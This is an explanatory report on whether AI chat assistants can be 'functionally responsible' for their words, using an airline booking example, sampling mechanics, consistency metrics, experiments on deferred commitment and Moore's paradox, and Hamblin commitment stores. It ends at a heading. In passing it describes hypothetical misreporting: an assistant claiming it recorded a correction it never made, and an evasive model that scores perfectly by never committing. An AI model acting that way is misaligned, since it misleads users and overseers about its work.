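# Functional responsibility in AI systems, and how it differs from moral responsibility and from consistent behaviour

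## What "responsible" can mean, and how a language model takes part in a conversation

Conversational AI systems answer questions, correct themselves, apologise and make promises, and people make plans based on the output. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can be responsible for its words or whether only the people who build and run it can. They disagree partly because they use the word "responsible" to mean different things. Functional responsibility is a middle position. It concerns whether a system's past words govern its later conduct, and leaves open whether anyone could fairly blame the system.

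Suppose a customer tells an airline's chat assistant that her booking is missing the "d" in her surname, Lindqvist. The assistant replies that name corrections are free until Friday and promises to make this one, and she closes the chat. The assistant has accepted her claim about the spelling, made its own claim about when corrections are free, and made a promise. Being responsible for the claim it accepted might mean treating the right spelling as settled when she writes again. Being responsible for its own claim might mean giving a source for the Friday deadline, or retracting the claim if it turns out to be false. The promise requires more, since somebody or something has to change the booking or tell her in time that the change will not happen.

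### Senses of the word

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal and moral.

Causal responsibility means being a cause. Their test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the customer decides not to phone the airline because the assistant has promised to fix her name, the assistant's message is one cause of her not phoning, since the rest of her circumstances would not have been enough to produce that outcome. Storms and typing errors can be causes in the same sense, so being a cause tells us very little about the assistant.

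Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The airline has given its assistant the task of handling name corrections, including this one. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible, instead treats anyone who fails in a role responsibility as a candidate for moral disapproval. On that usage, the airline's assistant would be open to blame whenever it failed at its task, yet the chapter also calls it absurd to hold present machines morally responsible. The distinction between tasks and duties is worth keeping because it avoids this problem.

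Legal responsibility, in the sense of liability, means being open to punishment or a claim for compensation. If the ticket's terms make corrections free until Friday and the airline charges for one on Thursday, the airline has broken its contract with the customer. The assistant is not a legal person, so it has not broken any contract.

Moral responsibility has two parts in this scheme, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to an actor when it came from the actor's voluntary agency, so that asking for the actor's reasons makes sense. The actor is accountable when it also deserves resentment, blame or a demand for an apology for falling short of some standard. If the assistant were morally responsible, a customer who found her name still wrong on Saturday could fairly resent the assistant as well as the airline. Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome.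 *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her eye and drops a tube of toxin, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she would be morally responsible for them only if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, adds a fifth type called virtue responsibility. This concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation, which includes whom an agent is responsible to as well as what it is responsible for. In the booking example, the assistant made its promise to one particular customer, not to the next person in the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that moral responsibility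 overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role and cause, and that philosophers still debate what sets it apart.

People distinguish some of these senses in their ordinary judgements and merge others. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each, using short stories adapted from real bail decisions. In one experiment a human or an AI program advised on bail, and in the other it made the decision. Participants rated eight notions of responsibility. They blamed AI and human agents, and saw them as causes, to a similar degree, and they expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave the AI clearly less present and future responsibility: having the task, the authority, the skill or the obligation. These findings concern what people attribute to AI, in a setting far from a customer-service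 chat, and cannot establish what responsibility any system has.

### Functional responsibility and behavioural consistency

The phrase "functional responsibility" has no settled meaning. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, report an engineering use. They ascribe responsibility to the agent that determines an action, and they note that people can describe the same action by its behaviour (Brutus stabbed Caesar), its outcome (he killed Caesar) or its purpose (he murdered Caesar). Functional responsibility is responsibility for the outcome. In the booking case, it belongs to whatever component leaves the booking reading "Lindqvist", even if that is a ten-line script that can't hold a conversation. Justifying the action is a separate matter, which Sileno and Zurek call accountability.

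The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic has developed a broader use of the term. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that society assigns responsibility as a role because holding someone to it encourages good behaviour and discourages bad. On this account, responsibility does not require free will or consciousness. It comes in degrees and is shared across a system of designers, users, organisations and machines. People design, oversee and update the machine, which is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically, but people keep ultimate responsibility for the whole arrangement. When something goes wrong, the aim is to improve future behaviour rather than find a culprit. The airline would delegate name corrections to the assistant, check how many go through,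 and reconfigure the assistant when one does not.

*Sharing moral responsibility with robots* (2008), an earlier paper by Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson, contains the phrase "functional responsibility feedback loops". The loops it describes run through people, in the procedures that designers, producers and maintenance staff use to handle risks and in society's understanding of the technology.

This functionalist use is practical because it lets an airline decide what to do without first settling whether machines have minds. But it places responsibility in the arrangement as a whole, so it leaves open whether the assistant's own promise affects its later behaviour. Suppose the assistant retained nothing of Tuesday's chat, and an employee read the day's transcripts each evening and made the corrections. The arrangement would work well and the assistant would fill its role in it, but nothing the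 assistant had said would affect what it did next.

The rest of this report uses a narrower definition. A system is functionally responsible when it keeps a record of what it has said or accepted, and that record changes what it later stands by, justifies, corrects, withdraws or carries out. The airline's assistant is functionally responsible for its promise if a record of the promise leads it to correct the booking or to tell the customer that it cannot. The system doesn't need to have feelings or deserve blame, but it does need to use the record. A transcript that no part of the system ever reads again would not qualify.

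Behavioural consistency, by contrast, means giving the same or compatible outputs when a question is repeated, reworded or asked later, whatever produces those outputs. A printed notice at the check-in desk is perfectly consistent. An assistant may tell a hundred customers "Friday" because it is given the same policy text each time, and not because of its earlier answers.

Consistency and functional responsibility can also conflict. Suppose that on Wednesday morning the airline moves the deadline from Friday to Thursday. An assistant that only reads out the current policy will tell everyone "Thursday", including the customer it told "Friday" the day before. A functionally responsible assistant would have to treat her differently from a newcomer who asks the same question, either by openly withdrawing the earlier statement or by arranging for the airline to honour it. Consistency depends on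 how outputs compare with each other. Functional responsibility is harder to judge from a transcript because it depends on how the outputs are produced, and in particular on whether the later answer would have been different if the earlier exchange had been.

The definition has a weakness, because earlier words in a chat nearly always affect later ones in some way. An effect alone is therefore not enough to count as "standing by" a claim. What else is required depends on what a language model does when it replies.

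### How a language model produces its side of the conversation

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text ends "Corrections are free until" and, to keep the example small, only three tokens have any chance: "Friday" with probability 0.70, "Thursday" with 0.20 and "Monday" with 0.10. The program draws one of them at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it:

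P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Once "Friday" is in the text, it influences everything that follows, including any defence of it. But with the same starting text, three draws in ten would have produced another day, and the reply would have continued from there.

Many systems let developers narrow the spread by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the three values become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one. An airline could therefore make its assistant far more consistent by lowering the temperature, without giving it any record of what it had told anyone.

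The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge stored in the weights "parametric memory" and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. Post-training adjusts the weights further, typically with sample dialogues and with scores for better and worse replies, until the model reliably continues a conversation as a helpful assistant would. Both stages shape how a model apologises or promises. In an ordinary deployment, neither stage runs during a conversation, so a promise the model makes to a customer doesn't change its weights.

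"The assistant" is a role within a text. A chat reaches the model as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's, usually after a system prompt containing the developer's instructions. Anthropic's *プロンプティングのベストプラクティス*, the Japanese edition of its prompting guide, advises developers to assign a role in the system prompt and notes that even one sentence affects behaviour and tone. The airline's system prompt might give the assistant a name and include the rules on corrections, and the same model weights may be answering for a bank at the same time.

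The model has access to the conversation only through the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The window of many current Claude models holds up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the tutorial's estimate. At each turn, the surrounding program sends the model the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier replies. Two messages later, the assistant can refer to its promise only because the promise is in the text it has just received.

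That record is not fully reliable. Some chat programs drop the oldest messages once the window fills. Others use what Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model replaces the conversation with a summary that may omit details. A summary might keep the misspelt surname but leave out the promise. The model may also fail to use text that remains, because accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. Many models write out working, or "thinking", before they reply, and on Anthropic's older models the interface removes the thinking of previous turns from the conversation. If the customer asks such an assistant why it said Friday, it can see its earlier answer but not the working behind it, so it has to construct a justification from what remains.

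When a chat ends, the window's contents do not carry over to the next one unless the developer has added a memory. In the Anthropic tutorial's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes a note, and on Thursday the program inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. An airline could store the assistant's promises in the same way, or keep them in its booking system. Without either record, the assistant would have no access to its earlier promises when the customer returned on Thursday.

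To carry out the promise, the model needs tools, which are outside programs it can call, such as one that edits bookings. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates three parts of such systems when it traces causes: the wrapper, which is the program that coordinates the system, the language model, and the tools. The model returns text and tool instructions, and the wrapper decides whether to approve them. The model can therefore output the sentence "I will make the correction" without the instruction that would make it. The tool may also fail, or wrongly report success. The paper assigns responsibility for rejecting a false report to the wrapper. The "assistant" that the customer deals with is the wrapper, model and tools together, so a record held by the wrapper can count as the system's own even if the model itself retains nothing.

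Words that appear as the assistant's may not have been produced by the model. With a technique called prefill, a developer writes the beginning of the assistant's message and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes the technique and suggests harmless uses. An opening brace makes the model go straight to structured data, and the bracketed name of Sherlock Holmes keeps it in character deep into a role-play. But a developer could as easily write "Corrections are free until Sunday" and let the model continue. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept prefill at the end of a conversation, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software company's changelog. However, the developer's program still assembles the history it sends, including earlier assistant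 messages, and can insert words there that the model never generated.

### Where the views divide

Two questions separate the main positions. The first is what a system needs beyond regular output to have functional responsibility. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes language models as "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data", and on that description a kept promise looks like one more likely continuation. Others think a system has functional responsibility once it keeps track of who has committed to what and acts on those commitments. The second question is what a system needs beyond functional responsibility to have moral responsibility. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that even intention, choice and control over one's actions would not be enough without a capacity for moral cognition, while Porter and colleagues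 rule out moral responsibility in present systems on the grounds that they cannot choose to act otherwise. Both questions would still be open even if an assistant remembered Tuesday's promise, corrected the booking on Wednesday and explained the delay.

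## The view that there is only regular output

Sceptics hold that a language model produces regular output and nothing more. In their view, when the airline's assistant says it will correct a booking, it produces a sentence that an employee might have written at that point in the chat, but nobody has made a promise. Some sceptics deny only that the model is morally responsible. Others also deny functional responsibility, arguing that an earlier promise affects later output only in the way any earlier text does. The case against moral responsibility is better developed, so it matters how much of it also applies to functional responsibility.

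### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, and so lack free will in this sense.
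5. Transformer-based systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise separates actions from mere events. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has chosen a course of action, and the friend can demand that she answer for it. Hurting a bystander during an epileptic seizure is a mere event because the person did not choose to do it.

Intentionality is what philosophers call aboutness. A person who sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about the dog, and the thought means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. Keshet calls the person's aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking an action as one's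 own. Someone who promises to return a book understands that she is the one who has to return it, can tell later whether she did, and can admit it if she didn't.

The premise about free will avoids the old dispute over determinism. For Keshet, an action is free when the agent acts for reasons and regards the action as her own, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Sampling therefore doesn't make a model's replies free, even though giving different replies to the same prompt can look like choosing between alternatives. Randomness varies the replies, but it doesn't make the model act for reasons or regard the replies as its own.

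Sampling can even select an answer to which the model gave a lower probability. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions that the log settled. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In those cases, about one in five sampled responses was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

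The argument depends mainly on the premise that models lack both intentionality and self-attribution. On intentionality, Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true or the model understands it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that symbols defined only through other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet thinks models that also take in images or sound do little better, because studies suggest that they rely mostly on the text. On self-attribution, Keshet holds that a model has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown an output. Writing out its reasoning first does not change this, since a model can generate several explanations and select the most frequent one without endorsing any of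 them.

### What the argument rules out

Someone can accept the premises about moral responsibility and free will and still hold that the airline's assistant is functionally responsible. The premise that commitment needs intrinsic intentionality is also compatible with functional responsibility, although the two sides would be using "commitment" differently. A standing order at a bank is a record that has meaning only because people give it one, but it still causes the rent to be paid on the first of each month. Keshet would say that the bank's computer hasn't committed to anything, but the working definition requires only a record with this kind of effect.

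It is harder to tell whether the denial of self-attributed action rules out functional responsibility. If it means that a model has no first-person point of view, the model can still have functional responsibility. But Keshet also claims that a model may state in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". A system that really could not connect a later output with an earlier one, and so could not defend, correct or withdraw the earlier one, would lack functional responsibility too.

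Keshet offers this as an illustration but does not test it. It is most plausible for two separate chats with no memory between them. If the earlier statement is part of the input, experiments can show whether the model uses it.

### From predicting tokens to owning nothing

Keshet's inference from how developers train a model to what the model lacks is weaker than it looks. The training objective determines which changes to the weights are rewarded, but not what the resulting weights compute. Suppose the training text includes a transcript in which a clerk promises a £40 refund and, two pages later, the customer asks how much the clerk promised. To predict "£40" reliably, a model has to use the earlier promise. An objective defined only in terms of tokens can therefore favour weights that keep track of promises. Finding out whether it has done so in a particular model requires examining that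 model.

The description of training is also incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining. But in reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model's own sampled replies are scored, and one that contradicts an earlier promise can lose points. A sceptic can fairly say that this only makes promise-keeping output more frequent, but that objection no longer rests on token prediction. The sceptic would then have to explain what would be missing if a record reliably changed what the system did.

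Keshet gives this explanation in reply to functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of its causal role. Keshet argues that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs without either having states that mean anything to it. But functionalists also count the causal relations among internal states, so two systems with identical outputs can differ functionally. One assistant might answer "yes, I promised that" because it has read a stored promise, and another because questions of that form usually get a yes. This difference is decisive for functional responsibility. A functionalist about responsibility can insist on it and still agree with Keshet that neither assistant is a fitting target of blame.

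The functionalist can also accept that a random draw is not a choice. A woman who can't decide between two weekends for visiting her aunt might toss a coin and write to say she will come on the later one. She then owes her aunt the visit because of the letter, even though a coin picked the date. Similarly, a sampled promise can matter functionally if it enters a record and the system acts on that record.

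Another sceptical argument does not depend on what happens inside a model. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that to undertake a commitment, one must occupy a position in a social practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlement to say it. In Fenoglio's view, only the humans occupy such positions in exchanges with language models. More capable models would not change this, since "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position.

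This means that experiments cannot test the view, but it also limits what someone who holds it can deny. Fenoglio accepts that a system may model its own operation and report on it reliably. Such a system could presumably also keep a record of its promises and act on them. The remaining disagreement is about whether the system has undertaken anything, and functional responsibility as defined here does not depend on the answer.

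### Measuring consistency

A sceptic who thinks that a well-behaved assistant is merely consistent needs a way to measure consistency. The simplest is to ask the same question many times and count how often two answers agree. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the chance that two independent samples match is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. With the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 from the earlier "Friday" example, the chance is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a match to about 0.83.

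Researchers can also reword the question and count how often the answer stays the same. An assistant should name the same day whether the customer asks how long corrections are free or when the airline starts charging for them. High agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on a particular wording. But a model can pass both tests by repeating the same false answer, and some philosophers argue that regularity cannot define a mistake.

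A third measure compares a claim with its negation. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, give a model some premises and ask in separate queries whether a conclusion φ follows from them and whether its negation ¬φ follows. For each query they compute the probability of YES as a share of the combined probability of YES and NO. Call the two results p(φ) and p(¬φ). A model shouldn't say yes to both, so the violation score is

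v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1).

A model can get a perfect score by saying no to everything. Mohammad and Hasan therefore add a commitment score,

c = p(φ) + p(¬φ),

which is low when the model affirms neither side. Since v = max(0, c − 1), any model whose commitment score is 1 or less has a violation score of zero, however badly it reasons.

Suppose the premises are the airline's policy, which makes corrections free until Friday, and φ is "corrections are free on Thursday". The table shows three invented models. Under Mohammad and Hasan's default rule, the verdict is "true" if p(φ) is at least 0.60 and exceeds p(¬φ) by at least 0.10, "false" if the same holds with φ and ¬φ swapped, and "uncertain" otherwise.

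| Model | p(φ) | p(¬φ) | Commitment c | Violation v | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | Uncertain |
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | True |
| Agreeable | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 0.70 | True |

The evasive model scores the same as the sound one if only violations are counted. If it gives the same two numbers for every question, its answers will never contradict each other, but they will give customers no useful information.

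Mohammad and Hasan tested four small models on 204 logic problems and found some near both extremes. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, but reached a verdict of true or false on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B reached a verdict on 79.4% but violated the negation rule on every problem. Two NOs are the right response when the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement, as in 62 of the problems. But Qwen2.5-3B was classed as uncertain on more than 90% of the problems of every kind, including those with a definite answer. The algebra applies to any model, but the scores are weak evidence about current systems because these are old models with one to three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

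The functionalist can agree with the sceptic that a good consistency score is no evidence of responsibility. None of these measures involves a record, and the "commitment" in the commitment score is only a readiness to say yes, which creates no obligation. But the evasive model also shows how functional responsibility differs from consistency. It has never told the customer that Thursday is free, so it has no such claim to defend or withdraw.

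### The secret number

A model's report about its own past can also mislead. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The model replies "DONE" and, when asked several turns later which number it chose, answers "7". Shkolnikov argues that this is not evidence that the model had chosen 7 earlier. The model's state depends on the text so far, and that text contains no chosen number. If a hundred users play the game with the same words, the model is in the same state in all hundred games until the last question. If the final answers differ, the difference must have arisen when the program sampled the last answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

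Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which have public weights, so the probability of each answer could be inspected. Each model received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly. The testing program itself wrote the reply "DONE" and the answers to some yes-or-no questions, so the text was identical in every run. When the models were asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

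The results changed once a choice was in the text. When the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate check that asked for the value listed under the chosen option, both models were right in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also sampled an option and wrote it into the conversation, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time. With a choice in the text, turn-to-turn changes in the reported secret almost disappeared. Earlier researchers had seen such changes and concluded that the model's belief was drifting.

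The sceptic sees this as a clear case of a model describing a past decision that never took place. The airline's assistant could do the same. If the customer asks on Wednesday whether it has noted her correction, it may answer "yes, I noted it yesterday" only because that is a likely reply.

The functionalist can accept all of this and point to the controls. Functional responsibility requires a record, and the bare game had none. When there was one, the models used it almost perfectly. The later answers followed even the randomly drawn option, much as the coin toss settled the weekend of the visit. A model that writes out its thinking could also make its own record by writing "7" in that text, and could use it for as long as the program keeps the text.

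Still, the controls tested little, because the models only had to report a choice that was visible to them and never had to act on it. In one control, the experimenter had written the "choice", and whether models can recognise their own text is a separate question.

### Answers settled before the model writes them

The guessing game might suggest that nothing is ever settled until the words appear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found otherwise for questions that have a right answer. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in a five-line form: the sum of one pair, the sum of the other pair, the total, "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues computed how strongly the model favoured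 one verdict over the other:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and a δ of −2 means the same for "no". The answer counts as settled at the earliest token where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which δ never changes sign. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict.

Over 96 runs, the verdict came at about token 43 on average, and the mean lead was 17 tokens. The leads were similar when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt or replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". In another task, where the model had to judge whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than the other, the verdict came at about token 37 and the mean lead was 31 tokens. The model was right in only 84% of those runs, and in eight runs it settled early on a wrong answer. The measure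 therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

Some of the lead in the evenness task arises because the line just before the verdict already reads "even" or "odd", so the model has in effect given its answer a few tokens early. The median lead was only 10 tokens, and the favoured verdict switched sides about four times per run. The lead in the comparison task is harder to explain this way, because the answer usually settled before the model had written out the sums. But the method works backwards from the final answer, so a constant bias towards "yes" would count as early settlement whenever the final answer was yes.

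Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the model's internal values to push it towards one verdict. The strongest setting moved δ by about 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and changed no final answers. They conclude that the measure does not give reliable control over what the model says.

These results are compatible with Shkolnikov's. The four numbers determine whether the sum is even, so the model can work out the answer from the text before giving its verdict. The guessing game, by contrast, contains nothing that would favour 7 in one run and 3 in another.

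Zhang and colleagues found that a model can form a preference for a whole answer well before it samples the token. The functionalist can use this against the view that the model has no answer until then. A sceptic can reply that this preference is one more probability. The functionalist need not dispute that, because functional responsibility concerns what happens after the model has told someone its verdict, for instance when it is told that it added up the numbers wrongly.

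### Asserting and reading aloud

The sceptic's remaining evidence concerns whether models grasp what an assertion demands of the speaker. The philosopher G.E. Moore noticed in 1942 that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half from a sheet of paper.

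Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences of this kind: eleven models with public weights from three families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: Moore's ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which matches how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often, so the models had not simply memorised a string of words.

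Zheng and colleagues then put the same words in a classroom setting, where a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models wrote out reasoning first and by 40 when they did not. In the same two conditions, the classroom setting raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 and 15 points, and changed acceptance of a Moore sentence that was not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") by −4 and 10. Most models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting and reading aloud.

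This looks like an understanding of assertion, but a further experiment suggests a different explanation. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that Robin might be in, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, they asked how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said a particular sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker should give matching answers, because the probability of a situation s once Robin has said u is proportional to the prior probability of s multiplied by the probability that Robin would say u in s:

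P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P(u | s)

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, then hearing it should rule that situation out.

Most models failed this test. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone who has seen the inspection report for a glass walkway and still can't believe it is safe. Many models answered that Robin would never use Moore's sentence there and would just say that the walkway was unsafe. Yet when given the sentence, the same models treated this situation as possible. With reasoning switched on, models made this type of error in 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. Only three models gave matching answers in every situation, and two of them did so only without reasoning.

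The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule. When they judged Moore's sentence without any context, they rejected it in 70% of the traces by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,741 traces, with and without context, and found none in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was in a position to assert. In the walkway case, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned the rule every time and used it to reject the sentence about half the time, although the context makes the sentence acceptable. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind a judgement, that all the sentences were English templates, and that larger commercial models might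 behave differently.

This is better evidence for the sceptic than the guessing game, because here the models had all the information they needed and most still did not use it consistently. The functionalist replies that the experiment tested how models judge Robin, whereas functional responsibility concerns what a system does about its own assertions. People also learn rules such as "don't say what you don't believe" without working them out from a theory of speakers, and someone who follows such a rule out of habit can still stand by her word. It would count against functional responsibility if a model told a customer "corrections are free until Friday", later said that it had no view on the matter, and neither withdrew the earlier statement nor explained the change. Zheng and colleagues did not test for this, so their results don't show whether models apply the rule they recite about Robin's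 claims to their own earlier claims.

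## The view that responsibility consists in keeping track of commitments

Moore's paradox concerns what a speaker may not add to her own assertion. A tradition in logic and philosophy generalises this, holding that every assertion, acceptance or promise changes what the speaker may go on to say and what others may ask of her. On this view, being responsible for one's words means having the resulting permissions and obligations. An observer can work these out without knowing what the speaker is thinking, which makes the view attractive to anyone who thinks a machine could be functionally responsible. However, an observer could assign such permissions and obligations to almost anything.

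### Commitment stores

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin developed the idea in *Fallacies*, a 1970 book about bad arguments. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton 2011) describes one of the book's dialogue games. Two players, White and Black, take turns. Each has a commitment store, a running list of statements that both players can see. A player adds a statement to her store by asserting it and removes it by saying "no commitment". She can also ask the other player whether a statement is true, ask why he holds it, or demand that he resolve a contradiction in his store.

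The stores list what speakers have committed themselves to, not what they believe. Mackenzie (2011) notes in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed", and that inner states played no part in his theory. Wells and Reed (2012) explain in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue* that speakers are committed to what they say even when they don't believe it. The airline assistant's statement that corrections are free until Friday would therefore go in its store whether or not a language model can believe anything. Mackenzie thinks this focus on public acts made Hamblin's work directly applicable to conversations between people and computers.

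Hamblin's rules define which dialogues are legal, not how people usually talk. After one player asks whether p, the other must answer that p, that not p, or that she isn't sure. A player who changes the subject breaks a rule, even if most players would have done the same. A player may legally contradict herself, but the other player can then demand that she resolve the contradiction, which she can do by withdrawing one of the two statements. Mohammad and Hasan's violation score, by contrast, penalises the contradiction itself.

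Hearers can take on commitments too. In a 1971 paper, Hamblin counts a speaker as committed to a statement when he makes it, when he agrees to it after someone else has made it, or when it clearly follows from other statements he has made or agreed to. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* notes that a hearer can accept a claim without saying so, simply by going on to the next topic. Under the rules of some later games, a statement enters both players' stores as soon as one of them makes it, unless it answers a challenge, so a hearer who disagrees has to say so.

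This is how the airline's assistant could become answerable for something it has only been told. When the customer reports the missing "d" and the assistant moves on to the deadline, it has accepted her spelling. If it writes to her the next day as "Linqvist", she can point out that it had accepted the correction. But it doesn't have to be able to prove the spelling. Wells and Reed describe a game by the computer scientist Tangming Yuan that separates assertions from concessions, which a player accepts only "for the sake of argument". An assistant that has only conceded the spelling could refer anyone who doubted it to the customer.

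Assertions carry stronger obligations, which differ between games. When one player asks "Why A?", Hamblin's rule allows the other to assert A again, withdraw it, or give a statement B together with the claim that B implies A. A printed notice at the check-in desk could satisfy this rule, since it repeats "free until Friday" to everyone who looks at it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue* includes a game with a stricter rule, under which the challenged player must present at least one argument in the next move. Unlike the notice, an assistant could comply by citing the fare conditions.

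A record of commitments also helps to expose evasions. In one of Walton's examples, Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake and cites a witness. Dana replies that the witness has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and demands that Dana prove Bob did not steal the rake. The record shows that Alfred still has an objection to answer. An assistant would be evading in the same way if it answered "Why Friday?" with "Can you show me that it isn't Friday?"

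Wells and Reed explain that retracting a statement removes a commitment, while denying it adds a contradictory one. If an assistant has said that a deadline is Friday, it can retract this by saying "I can no longer confirm the Friday deadline." If it instead says "the deadline is not Friday", it makes a new claim, which it may have to defend. Walton and Krabbe hold that the conditions for retraction depend on the type of dialogue, its goal and the speaker's role. A friend can usually withdraw a guess about the deadline freely, but an airline's official channel may have less freedom to withdraw what it has said.

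Some commitments never appear in the public list. Walton's game CBV also gives each player a private "dark-side" store, with rules for when its contents become known to the other players. Walton and Krabbe later made such commitments central to their account of persuasion. The customer may argue throughout as if the passport spelling settles the matter without ever saying so. The assistant would have to infer this commitment, since it would not appear in a log of her explicit statements.

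### From stores to scores

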